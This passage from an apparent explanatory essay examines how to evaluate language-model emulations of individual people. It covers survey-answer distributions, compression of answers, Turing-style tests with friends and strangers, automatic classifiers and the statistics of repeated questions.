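Probabilities were better in every case, usually by a factor of four or more. The figures exclude unusable replies, which were common for some models. Llama-3.1-8B failed to return valid probabilities 57% of the time on the US survey and 85% of the time on the world survey, and Haiku failed 40% of the time on the world survey.

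The two prompts can give very different results even when the emulation's estimates are the same. Suppose it correctly estimates that each of a thousand residents has a 60% chance of answering A, a 30% chance of B and a 10% chance of C. If asked for each resident's most likely answer, it says A a thousand times, and its total variation distance from the town is 0.4. If asked for probabilities, it gives 60%, 30% and 10%, and the distance is zero.

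Running a model at a normal level of randomness isn't enough to restore the variety. Chen and colleagues used the models' default temperature of 1, but the two Claude models changed only 1% to 3% of their single answers on the US survey between runs. Asking for an explanation first may make things worse. In the noodle experiment, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.264 when models answered directly, 0.286 when they reasoned freely before answering and 0.290 when they followed a set structure. These differences are small, but people usually expect reasoning to help. Moon and colleagues suggest that writing a justification commits the model to one answer.

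Asking for probabilities doesn't correct the relations between groups and answers. On the US survey, both Claude models' typical overstatement of how much a person's group matters was slightly larger with probabilities than with single answers. Individual accuracy on that survey changed much less than the fit to the totals. It rose by one to three percentage points for three of the models and fell from 58.7% to 58.3% for Haiku, although Haiku's divergence fell from 0.090 to 0.011.

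### Right totals, wrong people

The total variation distance between an emulation's answers and the real ones can't exceed the share of people the emulation gets wrong, because each wrong answer moves only one person from one total to another. An emulation that matches 73% of answers therefore has a distance between 0 and 0.27. Where it falls in that range depends on how far the errors cancel out. For example, if the emulation mistakes 100 supporters of the tax for opponents and 100 opponents for supporters, it makes 200 errors but its totals are still correct.

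The limit doesn't apply in reverse, since shuffling the emulated answers among residents doesn't change the distribution of answers to any question. Keeping each resident's answers together also preserves the correlations between questions.

Wang and colleagues measured how accurately three models predicted individual answers and the overall distribution of answers as the models received more information about each person. On average both kinds of accuracy improved, but in 26% of the steps they moved in opposite directions. When Qwen3-235B was given more information about respondents who had rated the effect of immigrants on their country, it predicted more individuals correctly. But its overuse of "quite good" grew from 4 to 13 percentage points, and total variation distance rose from 0.20 to 0.22. On a task about Chinese social media users' reactions to the collapse of a coffee company's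 share price, the distance fell from about 0.16 to 0.12 while individual accuracy dropped by about 5%. Some of the reversals are probably chance, since many of the changes were only a percent or two. Still, they show that a researcher can't assume that an improvement in one kind of accuracy means the other has improved.

Fine-tuning has produced a much larger split between the spread of a model's answers and their accuracy about how people differ. Peng and colleagues, who ran the mega-study, had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers, and Ahn and colleagues compared it with the original model. The median spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the person-by-item signal that it recovered, measured as a share of the variance in deviations, fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini reduced the recovered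 signal from 5.67 points to 0.52. Fine-tuning did not bring either model closer to the average answers.

In the model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned, exact match rose and most of the distortions shrank, so fine-tuning does not always improve one at the expense of the other. Their model had trained on other people's answers to the same questions it was tested on, while the mega-study's model was tested on new ones. That may explain the difference, although the models and the material also differed.

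### Whether compression is peculiar to language models

A defender of emulation can reply that any predictor with limited information gives answers that are too similar. The best single guess about a stranger is close to the average, differing from it only as far as the available information justifies. For numerical answers, the guesses with the smallest squared error have a standard deviation r times that of people's answers, where r is the correlation between the guesses and the answers. With r = 0.5, even an ideal predictor's guesses would have half the spread of people's answers.

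Ku and colleagues tested this on a 2024 Taiwanese election survey. They gave three language models each respondent's demographics and answers to 28 questions, and asked them to predict that respondent's answers to 14 others. They compared the results with those of two conventional methods that had learned from other respondents' answers to those 14 questions.

| Method | Exact match | Ratio of standard deviations |
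|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Random forest, demographics and 28 answers | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |

The conventional methods also compressed the answers, and two of the three language models compressed them less than the random forest, which combines many decision trees. Ku and colleagues conclude that compression comes at least partly from the prediction task. The language models had some advantage in this comparison because their prompts included the overall distribution of answers to each question. They were also less accurate than the random forest, so part of their wider spread must have been error. The ratio also varied widely between questions. For gpt-oss, it was 0.32 on a question about strong leaders and 1.24 on one about independence from China.

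To test whether safety training narrows the models' answers, the researchers also removed the part of each model's internal activity that makes it refuse requests. The ratio rose slightly for gpt-oss and fell for the other two models, so safety training doesn't seem to narrow answers consistently.

Park and colleagues' results are similar. Decision trees trained on survey answers and demographics had a ratio of 0.85, while the emulations built from interviews, survey answers or both had ratios from 0.83 to 0.87. They note that the demographic emulation's answers, at 0.70, were much more compressed than the trees' answers, but the trees had far more information about each person. The ratio of 0.38 for demographics alone in Taiwan suggests that a conventional method given only demographics might have done worse than the emulation.

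In the mega-study, the limited information about each person would justify even more compression than Ahn and colleagues found. GPT-4.1's predicted deviations correlated with the real ones at about 0.21, so the best numerical guesses would have had roughly a fifth of the human spread. The model's answers had 63% of the human spread, which is more than its accuracy about individuals justified but still too little to represent the population.

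So the reply is correct that compression isn't peculiar to language models, but it explains less about the correlations between questions. Limited information does strengthen these correlations, because a predictor given little more than a person's party will make every opinion follow the party. The decision trees produced correlations 1.45 times as strong as people's. The interview-and-survey emulation's were 1.74 times as strong and the demographic emulation's 2.83 times, although the trees are again a generous comparison for the demographic emulation.

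An emulation with limited information can still reproduce the spread of a town's answers. If its probabilities are right given what it knows, their average over all residents equals the town's distribution, even when it knows nothing about any of them. The spread narrows when those probabilities are reduced to one best answer per person. Drawing each answer at random from the probabilities would restore the spread of every question, but it would also produce more mistakes about individuals. Drawing the answers separately can also distort the relations between questions. If half the town wants both the library and the car park and half wants neither, an emulation with no information about individuals will correctly give each project a 50% chance. Separate draws would then produce a town in which about half the residents want only one of the projects. To avoid this, a researcher would have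 to ask for the probabilities of combinations of answers, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of questions.

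## Asking judges to tell the emulation from the person

Alan Turing proposed the imitation game in 1950. In its first form, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man pretends to be her. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before, so the standard was how well a human impersonator did. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) note in *Who are you?* that the well-known figures of five minutes and 70% come from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

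Later versions mostly dropped the man and the woman and had judges tell a human from a machine. In the two-party version, a judge talks with one partner and decides whether it is human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, and real people for humans in 66%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) repeated the test with five-minute conversations. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, real people 67%, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 22%.

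In a two-party test, GPT-4's pass rate of 54% should be compared with the 67% for real people, not with 50%, because a trusting judge calls nearly everyone human and a suspicious one nearly no one. If half the conversations had been with GPT-4 and half with people, judges would have been right about 56% of the time, which is poor but better than guessing.

In the three-party version, the judge talks with a human and a machine and has to pick the human, so guessing gives 50% however suspicious the judge is. Jones and Bergen later ran this version too. Wellyanto and colleagues report that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when it was prompted to adopt a persona. A perfect imitation would be picked about half the time, so the judges were detecting a real difference between GPT-4.5 and the people but mistaking it for a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

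The 73% also measures success at seeming human, which is different from seeming like Ana. GPT-4.5 wasn't imitating the people it competed with, and it could have won with the same persona every time, much as a flat predictor can score well by predicting the same answer for everyone. Judges can test an emulation of Ana only if they know something about her.

### Picking out the real answer

The simplest such test uses written answers and no conversation. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's works. The researchers asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, collected four answers to each from the model without choosing the best ones, and asked 425 participants to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. The 25 experts on his work succeeded 51% of the time, where guessing would give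 20%.

Choosing among five answers is harder than choosing between two, so the 51% needs converting before it can be compared with results from two-answer tests. Suppose the experts recognised Dennett's answer in a share k of cases and guessed in the rest. Then k + (1 − k)/5 = 0.51, which makes k about 39%. With one emulated answer instead of four, the same experts would have been right 0.39 + 0.61/2, or about 69% of the time. This conversion is rough because real judges also have hunches, but it shows that the experts did considerably better than a score of 51% on a two-answer test.

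Dennett left a large body of published work for a model to learn from, but most people don't. *How Well Can LLMs Echo Us?* (Ng, Tse and colleagues, 2024) tested emulations of ten ordinary people, using a framework called ECHO. Each person filled in a questionnaire about their background, personality, tastes and ways of communicating, which the researchers gave to the models. The person and the emulations then answered the same questions in writing. At least seven acquaintances of each person read ten pairs of answers and picked the answer in each pair that the person had written.

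Across seven methods, acquaintances picked the emulation 43% of the time. The best method, a user-configured version of ChatGPT, reached 48%. That is close to the 50% expected of a perfect imitation, but it is less informative than it sounds because the margin of error could be large. With 200 judgements, for example, it would be about 7 points either way.

The researchers had also made the acquaintances' job harder. They corrected spelling, capital letters and spacing in all the answers so that judges would assess the person's thinking rather than their typing. They ruled out live conversation because a judge could expose a model by asking what time it was. Both decisions are reasonable, but the corrections remove habits, such as never using capital letters, that friends could use to recognise the person.

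Emulations did better on questions about the person's own life, feelings and plans than on general questions about ethics, logic or philosophy. Averaged over the question types, acquaintances picked the emulation 47% of the time on personal questions and 39% on general ones. If acquaintances recognized emulations by their ignorance of the person, we would expect emulations to do worse on the personal questions. They may have done better because GPT-4 wrote those questions to fit each participant's background, and the emulations had been given a description of that background. On general questions the model had less relevant information and may have fallen back on its usual way of writing.

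### Three minutes with someone you know

Conversation gives judges more evidence, because they can follow up on a strange reply. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 114 participants chat for three minutes at a time with either a person they knew or an AI system imitating that person. Twelve people served as targets. Each chat started from a prompt, either impersonal (whether pineapple belongs on pizza) or personal (a favourite holiday). Afterwards the participant said whether the partner had been the human or an AI, and then learned the answer.

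The researchers built some emulations by giving a large commercial model a sample of the person's chats, and others by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on the person's messages. Most of the emulations also had a memory, a store of summaries of past conversations that the system could search for relevant ones.

| Chat partner | Judged human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sample of chats and memory | 5% |
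| o1, sample of chats and memory | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sample of chats and memory | 25% |
| Llama, 500 training examples and memory | 25% |
| Llama, 4,000 training examples and memory | 35% |
| Llama, full message history, no memory | 42% |
| Llama, full message history and memory | 44% |
| The actual person | 71% |

The best system passed in 44.44% of its conversations. Because this is a two-party test, that rate should be compared with the 70.53% for the actual people, and the 26-point gap is far too large to be chance. The gap between 42% and 44% is well within the margin of error, so the table doesn't show that memory helped a fully trained model to pass. A small model trained on 500 examples of someone's messages did as well as the best of the much larger models without such training.

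Participants had to answer "human" or "AI", which isn't quite the same as answering "my friend" or "somebody else". They could identify the large models because the replies were too polished and too enthusiastic, which a stranger might also have noticed. A low pass rate in this test can therefore mean that a system failed to sound like the particular person, or just that it didn't sound human. Even the real people passed only 71% of the time, with their own acquaintances taking them for machines in the remaining chats.

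### Friends and strangers

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, gave the same replies to judges who knew the target and judges who didn't. The target was a volunteer who contributed about ten years of private messages (72,652 messages in 12,151 conversations). From these they built five emulations on the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One was fine-tuned on the messages. Two used the model without fine-tuning but looked up relevant messages before replying, one with a standard search and the other with a more elaborate memory system. The other two each combined fine-tuning with one of these lookup methods.

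The volunteer and all five emulations replied to 60 prompts. Half were everyday chat, such as asking what news the volunteer had seen recently, and half asked about lasting opinions and preferences, such as whether the volunteer cared more about facts or opinions when reading the news. For each prompt, judges saw the six replies in random order and ranked them by how likely each was to come from the volunteer. Seven of the judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and none was a close relative. The other five were strangers who had read a short profile covering work, education and demographics.

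The strangers ranked replies from the untrained model with the memory system above the volunteer's real replies (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸). The friends put the real replies first more often than those of any emulation, and ranked them above those of the best emulation, a fine-tuned model with the memory system, at p ≈ 0.006. These p-values probably overstate the certainty, because they treat every comparison as independent although the same few judges made all of them. Still, the two groups' preferences went in opposite directions, which a difference in how well they could tell the replies apart wouldn't explain.

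Strangers also preferred a different emulation from friends. Their favourite was a model that only looked things up, without fine-tuning, which was the kind friends found least convincing. Friends preferred fine-tuned models, especially those that could also look things up. In direct comparisons, a fine-tuned model with message search beat the same search without fine-tuning 69% of the time. Testing only with strangers would therefore have led a developer to choose the wrong system.

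When asked whether they were drawn to big cities or smaller ones, the volunteer chose big cities outright and gave a reason. The strangers' favourite system also leaned towards big cities, but added that it sometimes wanted the quiet of a small town. Such a thoughtful, balanced reply may sound perfectly human to someone who has only read a profile, but a friend knows whether the volunteer talks like that.

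Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly captures how a person writes and that looking up old messages mainly keeps their opinions consistent. They also gave the best system more and more years of the volunteer's messages and measured how many words its replies shared with the volunteer's. The overlap grew with up to about eight years of history, then levelled off and fell slightly, possibly because the volunteer had changed since writing the older messages.

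The study did not include a retest. The volunteer gave only one reply to each prompt, so we don't know how friends would rank a second genuine reply written in a different week. If they often ranked it below an emulation's reply, the emulation's loss to the first reply would seem less serious.

### A friend as the impersonator

Wellyanto and colleagues returned to Turing's design, with three parties and a human impersonator, but made the target a particular person. In their Personal Imitation Game, an interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with the target and with someone impersonating the target. All three know one another. To keep the interrogator from asking about personal details, such as last year's birthday present, the researchers set three topics on which nobody had special knowledge: getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, stopping a runaway train, and defusing a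 bomb in a museum.

The first games had only human players. Ten groups of three friends each played three rounds for money, rotating so that everyone took every role. Interrogators identified the real target in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), though their average confidence was 80%. In the other 13 rounds, the interrogator chose the wrong friend despite claiming to know the target well and having just chatted with them for ten minutes.

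The researchers then built an AI impersonator of the paper's lead author. It could search 434,085 messages, 39% of them sent by him, from 4,637 of his conversations between 2013 and 2024. Before every reply, the system looked up the 50 most relevant stretches of these messages and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with his scores on a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The model had no special training on him. A built-in delay made the impersonator type at a human pace.

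Ten pairs of the author's friends, all men who had known him for 2 to 13 years, played three rounds without knowing that an AI was involved.

- In round 1, the AI took the author's place and one friend tried to impersonate him. The other friend picked the AI as the real author in 7 of 10 rounds.
- Round 2 was an ordinary game among humans, included to keep up the deception. The author was the interrogator and identified the target in 5 of 10 rounds.
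- In round 3, each friend chatted separately with the author and the AI. The friends picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds and the AI in 7.

The author wasn't in round 1, so judges had no correct choice. The 7 out of 10 result compares two imitations, and the friend had to improvise his from memory while the AI had ten years of messages. Round 3 is the test of whether judges could tell the AI from the author himself.

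Several features of round 3 could have shifted the result. The author was answering two chats at once, which may have made him slower or less like himself and so helped the AI. The friends had all read the AI's messages in round 1, so they might have learned its habits or come to accept them as his. The topic also changed from round to round, so nobody can separate its effect from that of swapping the AI's role. The author had also designed the system, chosen the judges from his friends and played the target.

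### What 13 out of 20 can show

None of these results differs reliably from chance, as Wellyanto and colleagues say. If the friends in round 3 had been guessing, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 would turn up 26% of the time. Twenty rounds were too few to establish whether friends could tell the AI from the author.

The 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 20 runs from about 43% to 82%. If the true rate were 43%, friends would mistake the AI for the author slightly more often than they recognised him, whereas at 82% they would recognise him more than four times out of five, and the two would be clearly distinguishable.

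A small enough study will nearly always find a result "not distinguishable from chance", whatever the quality of the emulation. Suppose friends really pick the author 65% of the time. A study with 20 rounds needs at least 15 correct choices to reach the usual 5% significance level, and would get that many only about a quarter of the time. If the true rate were 80%, one such study in five would still find no significant difference from chance.

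To claim that judges can't tell the two apart, a researcher has to decide beforehand how small a difference counts as none. The margin might be 10 points, so that the claim means a true rate between 40% and 60%. The usual procedure then accepts the claim if the whole 90% confidence interval falls inside those limits. Even a result of exactly 10 out of 20 would fail, since its interval runs from about 33% to 67%. When judges really are guessing, the number of independent rounds needed for an 80% chance of success is roughly

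n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / margin²

This gives about 210 rounds for a margin of 10 points and about 860 for a margin of 5. If the true rate were 53% rather than 50%, the study would need more rounds. The researcher also has to fix the margin before seeing the data, because anyone who has seen the result can choose a margin wide enough to fit it.

A large study can also reach the wrong conclusion if the game is too hard for the judges. When only people played, interrogators couldn't reliably tell a friend from another friend impersonating him, at least not in 30 rounds. Yet the impersonators still had their own opinions, memories and habits, not the target's. So an emulation that passes as often as they did has only matched an amateur impersonator in a ten-minute conversation. Researchers need to show that their judges can catch a known impostor before treating a pass as strong evidence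 that an emulation is faithful.

### What judges go by

After each session, Wellyanto and colleagues interviewed the players about how they had decided. In the all-human games, most groups relied on four cues: choice of words, small typing habits such as misspellings and emojis, signs of being organised and responsible, and signs of being outgoing. They rarely mentioned the target's values and preferences, partly because few people reveal their politics when discussing topics such as rescuing an elephant. But judges in the 2023 study by Jones and Bergen, who could talk about whatever they liked, also decided mainly by linguistic style (35%) and by social and emotional traits (27%).

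The AI impersonator's style persuaded some friends but gave it away to others. Of the seven friends who chose it over the author, five said they had relied on style. Others thought it overdid the style. It used too many emojis, opened three messages in the same way, and used one of the author's favourite expressions early in a conversation, though he usually saves it for the end. One friend called the other players incompetent and became suspicious when the AI didn't argue, as the author would have. The prompt may explain some of this, since it included an instruction to stay on topic. It also included an instruction not to repeat messages, but this had little effect.

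In the chats that Shi and colleagues organised, the judges' best method was to ask about something current, such as the latest Super Bowl halftime show or the weather where the partner was. Asking outright whether the partner was an AI didn't work, because the models stayed in character. The only things about the judges that predicted how well they did were how often they texted with the person and how much experience they had with AI. Siblings and close friends who seldom texted with the person struggled, which suggests that knowing someone well helps less than knowing how they write.

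Judges rely most on a person's way of speaking, but this added very little to the accuracy of Park and colleagues' interview emulation, so an emulation can answer surveys almost as well without it.

### Automatic judges

A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, can replace the human judge. Researchers collect the person's and the emulation's responses to the same items, label each response with its source, and train the classifier on some of them. They then test it on responses to items it hasn't seen, so that it can't succeed by memorising. If half the test responses come from each source, an accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no usable difference, and 100% means it identified the source of every response correctly.

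The labels matter because a judge can detect a difference without knowing which texts are human. Ng and colleagues also used language models as judges, without training them for the task, and found that GPT-4 could detect differences between human and machine texts but couldn't work out which were human. The strangers in the study by Guo and colleagues consistently preferred the wrong replies, but a judge who is wrong 80% of the time has detected a difference just as surely as one who is right 80% of the time. A classifier trained on labelled examples would learn which side of the difference is human.

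Classifiers can compare thousands of responses and notice differences that no friend would see, but those differences can be trivial. If the emulation always ends its messages with a full stop and Ana never does, a classifier may reach 100% accuracy without learning anything about her views. Researchers can remove such traces first, as Ng and colleagues did with spelling, but they have to decide which traces are accidental and which belong to the person. They can also train a classifier to separate Ana's January answers from her June ones. If that works too, some of the differences between Ana and the emulation may be of the same kind as the differences between her own answers at different times.

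A classifier that fails shows only that this classifier failed. Another one, or the same one with more data, might succeed. Dwork and colleagues build this limitation into the definition of a pass in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020). They consider a predictor that gives each individual a probability of some yes-or-no outcome, such as voting. A test, which they call a distinguisher, receives an individual together with an outcome and either accepts or rejects. The outcome is sometimes what the individual really did and sometimes the result of a coin toss weighted by the predictor's probability. The predictor passes if, for every test A in a chosen class,

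|Pr(A accepts real outcomes) − Pr(A accepts simulated outcomes)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance fixed in advance.

In a hypothetical town, half the residents are over 60, and 80% of them vote, compared with 40% of the younger residents. One predictor gives everyone a 60% chance of voting. If the only test in the class accepts anybody who voted, it accepts 60% of both real and simulated outcomes, so the predictor passes. A second test, which accepts only people over 60 who voted, accepts 40% of the real cases (half of 80%) but 30% of the simulated ones (half of 60%), so with a tolerance of 5 points the predictor fails. A better predictor, which gives older people an 80% chance and younger people 40%, passes both tests. It might still fail a third test that used other information about the residents, such as whether they had voted last time.

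Passing is therefore relative to a class of tests, and a richer class sets a higher standard. The class could even contain every test that a computer can run in reasonable time. Dwork and colleagues say that even the most sceptical scientist couldn't refute a predictor that passed all of those by observation alone. Nobody can run every such test, so anyone who claims in practice that a predictor passes has to say which tests the claim covers.

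Human judges form similar classes. Strangers with a profile can check whether a reply suits someone of that age and occupation, and friends can also check it against years of messages. The emulations that Guo and colleagues tested could satisfy the strangers and fail with the friends for the same reason that the first predictor fails once a test takes age into account. The more the emulation's response distribution overlaps with the person's, the less a single response can reveal, even to an ideal judge.

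Of Ana's two emulations, only the sampler would pass under this definition, which compares real outcomes with outcomes drawn from the stated probabilities. The sampler answers A, B and C as often as Ana does, so it passes every test that uses one answer at a time. The predictor always answers A, so it fails a very simple test that accepts any answer other than A. That test accepts 40% of Ana's answers and none of the predictor's.

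## Why passing one test does not imply passing another

Suppose a judge gets one reply from Ana and one from the predictor, the emulation that always says A, and picks the more typical reply as hers. With probability 0.6 Ana also says A, so the judge has to toss a coin. With probability 0.4 she says B or C, and the judge picks the predictor's A. The judge therefore takes the emulation for Ana

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 70%

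of the time, although it never gives two of her three answers. A judge who picked the less typical reply would be right 70% of the time on the same evidence.

Picking the less typical reply as the human's fails when the person really is predictable. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as machine-written, and the essays that all seven flagged were unusually predictable. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average rate fell to 12%.

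Both rules go wrong because the judge doesn't know how the emulation usually answers. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) point out in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* that a judge who knows only what people say makes as many errors with a perfect model as with one that always returns the same plausible sentence. They measured how much this matters by training a simple classifier to separate human sentences from a model's. One version used only crowdworkers' ratings of how typical each sentence was, and another also used the sentence's probability under the model.

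Lowering the model's temperature, or randomness, cut the accuracy of the ratings-only classifier on news summaries from 71% to 54%, but raised the accuracy of the classifier that also saw the probabilities from about 74% to 87%. The summaries had become harder to distinguish from human ones by quality, even though their lack of variety made them easier to detect. The models are old and each test used only 200 sentences, but a 13-point change is too large to attribute to chance.

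### More answers from one source

An ideal judge knows both response distributions. Suppose this judge receives n answers to the same question, all from Ana or all from the predictor, with equal chances of either. A single B or C proves that the source is Ana. If every answer is A, the predictor is the better guess, and that guess is wrong only when Ana happened to say A n times in a row. Ana is the source half the time, so the judge is right with probability

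1 − 0.6ⁿ/2

which is 70% for one answer, 96% for five and 99.7% for ten. If the source might instead be the sampler, which draws from Ana's own probabilities, the judge stays at 50% however many answers arrive.

The general rule depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions. For each possible answer, the ideal judge picks the source more likely to give it and errs when the other source gave it. As Schnell shows, adding up these errors gives

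lowest possible error rate = ½ × (1 − total variation distance)

Ana and the predictor are 0.4 apart, so the lowest error for a single answer is 30%. For n independent answers, the distance between the two sets of answers grows to 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which gives the formula above.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the best judge's error shrinks exponentially with the number of independent samples whenever the two distributions differ. They put the number of samples needed at about 1/δ², where δ is the distance between the distributions for a single sample. Suppose an emulation answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, a distance of 0.1 from Ana's own distribution. By my normal approximation, an ideal judge needs roughly 230 answers to be right 95% of the time, and about 900 if the distance is halved.

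The 1/δ² rule overstates how many answers are needed to tell an emulation from the person when the emulation never gives some of the person's answers. Someone who says A nine times in ten is 0.1 away from an emulation that always says A, but 22 answers are enough, because a single answer other than A can't have come from the emulation.

These figures assume that both sources are equally likely beforehand. If only one source in a hundred is an emulation, then after five A's in a row there is an 11% chance that the predictor gave them, and the judge should still guess Ana. After ten in a row, the chance is 63%.

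Test results also depend on the question. If Ana always names the same religion, asking about it a hundred times can't distinguish her from the predictor, but it would quickly expose an emulation that draws its answers from the whole town. More generally, Schnell notes that a judge who can choose each question based on earlier replies can do at least as well as one with a fixed list, and sometimes much better.

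### Why people are hard to ask repeatedly

Researchers can rerun an emulation with no memory of its earlier answers, but they can't do the same with Ana. In *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020) returned to a question after about 20 minutes and 127 other questions. They found that 60% of respondents could reproduce their earlier answer, and attributed 17% to memory. It didn't help to have respondents judge the grammar of sentences for a minute to interfere with their memory.

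Telling people that a question is being repeated doesn't make their answers independent. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked participants the same questions several times in a row and told them the questions were repeated. According to their later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), 71% still gave different answers. If some of them varied their choices on purpose, their answers would differ more often than independent draws from a fixed distribution.

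A longer delay weakens memory. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, asked 3,809 members of a German panel to reproduce answers they had given on 11-point scales four months earlier. People claimed to remember in 31% of cases and were right in 34% of those. When they said they didn't remember and had to guess, they were right 27% of the time. If the 7-point difference is due to memory, memory explains about 2% of all answers. That may be too high, since people with firm opinions may be more inclined to think they remember. But four months also gives Ana time to change her mind.

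Paraphrasing the question is another option. Schwarz and colleagues cite an argument that changing the answer scale somewhat reduces the memory problem. But a new wording can change the answer, so the emulation has to get the same wordings in the same order as the person.

Researchers can also ask Ana ten different questions once each. If she gives her likeliest answer to each with probability 0.6, independently of the others, she will give all ten likeliest answers 0.6% of the time. The ideal judge then does as well as it would with ten answers to one question, but it has to know her answer probabilities for all ten questions.

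Most studies spread the questions over many people instead. One answer per person isn't enough, because *Outcome Indistinguishability* points out that observed outcomes alone can't show whether individual probabilities are all 0 or 1 or somewhere in between. Asking each person twice shows how often people repeat their answers on average. But that rate is 46% both in a town of Anas and in a town where 19% of people always repeat themselves and the rest choose evenly among the three options. The overall share of C answers would distinguish the towns, since it is 10% in the town of Anas and at least 27% in the other. Asking each person a third time would also distinguish them, because all three answers match 24% of the time in the town of Anas and 28% in the other.

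### Six emulations of one town

Simple emulations can pass some tests perfectly and fail others. In an example town, two thirds of the residents answer like Ana, and the other third choose A, B and C with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The town's totals are 50% A, 40% B and 10% C, and each resident's retest agreement is 46%. The six emulations work as follows.

- Commonest answer: it says A for everyone.
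- Reassigned sheets: it gives each resident the completed questionnaire of another, randomly chosen resident.
- Likeliest answer: it always gives the resident's own most probable answer, like the predictor.
- Town draws: it draws every answer at random from the town's totals.
- Lookup table: it returns the answer that the resident gave in an earlier interview.
- Own draws: it draws from the resident's own probabilities, like the sampler.

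The table compares them with a new answer from each resident. "Drop if reassigned" is the number of exact-match points an emulation loses when its predictions are assigned to the wrong residents. For the last column, a friend sees one reply from the resident and one from the emulation, and picks the one more typical of the resident.

| Emulation | Exact match | Ratio to retest | Drop if reassigned | Distance from town totals | Repeats itself | Friend picks emulation |
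|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 50% | 109% | 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 55% |
| Reassigned sheets | 42% | 91% | 0 | 0 | 100% | 44% |
| Likeliest answer | 60% | 130% | 13 | 0.17 | 100% | 70% |
| Town draws | 42% | 91% | 0 | 0 | 42% | 44% |
| Lookup table | 46% | 100% | 4 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Own draws | 46% | 100% | 4 | 0 | 46% | 50% |

Always giving the most common answer scores higher than the residents' own retest without using any information about them, because the residents' answers vary and this one doesn't. Its 55% with friends looks like near-perfect imitation, but that figure is an average of 70% for residents like Ana and 25% for those who prefer B.

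The reassigned sheets reproduce the town's totals and the relations between questions because every sheet comes from a real person. They also reach 91% of the retest score, even though each sheet is matched to the wrong person. Friends do slightly better than chance at telling them from the person's own answers, but a study would need about 550 independent rounds for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 44% error rate from the 50% expected by guessing.

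Giving each resident's most likely answer produces the best exact match and persuades friends most often, but it also removes C from the town's answers and makes everyone perfectly consistent. Town draws get every question's totals right, but they draw each answer separately, so they lose the relations between questions that the reassigned sheets keep.

The lookup table would score 100% if researchers tested it on the answers it had stored. Against new answers, it scores exactly as well as the residents' own retest, and among these columns only its perfect consistency distinguishes it from real residents. Own draws match real residents in every column. They fail only if the goal is the highest exact match, where they score 14 points lower than the most likely answer.

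### The implications that hold

An emulation matches a person completely if it gives every combination of answers, across all questions and repeated askings, with the same probability as the person. If every resident were emulated this way, the totals, the relations between questions and the rates of repetition would also match, because they can be calculated from those probabilities. No judge could do better than guessing at telling the emulation from the person. Its exact match would equal the person's retest but not exceed it, so it would fall short of the highest possible exact match for someone like Ana.

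An emulation can match each resident's distribution of answers on every question separately and still miss how those answers vary together. Suppose Ana is gloomy on half of all days. On those days she wants to cut both public services and foreign aid, and on the others she wants to keep both. An emulation that draws the two answers independently matches her distribution on each question, but half the time it gives answers that cut only one of them, which Ana never does. It would still give correct overall results for each question, since those are averages over residents.

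An emulation that gets every recorded answer right also gets the totals and relations in those records right. But as the lookup table shows, it may not vary the way people do.

If an ideal judge can't tell two sources apart using ten answers, it can't do so using only three of them, because it could already have ignored the other seven. The reverse doesn't hold when answers from the same person are related. For example, one town might be full of people whose answers vary like Ana's, while another has the same totals but each resident always repeats the same answer. A judge needs at least two answers per resident to tell these towns apart.

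### Whether real systems behave like this

Each way of passing one test and failing another has been measured in real systems, though these systems do better than the table's extreme cases, such as shuffled questionnaires. For example, GPT-4.1's predictions distinguished between participants to a small but real degree, and this almost disappeared when Ahn and colleagues assigned the predictions to the wrong people.

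In Park and colleagues' study, emulations built from demographics alone did barely better than always giving the most common answer. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 made it more like the reassigned sheets, because its answers became nearly as varied as people's but captured less about how individuals differ. Claude Opus 5.5 repeats itself much more often than people do, as the likeliest-answer emulation does. In Chen and colleagues' tests, asking Claude Haiku 4.5 for probabilities brought it much closer to the American totals but made it slightly less accurate about individuals.

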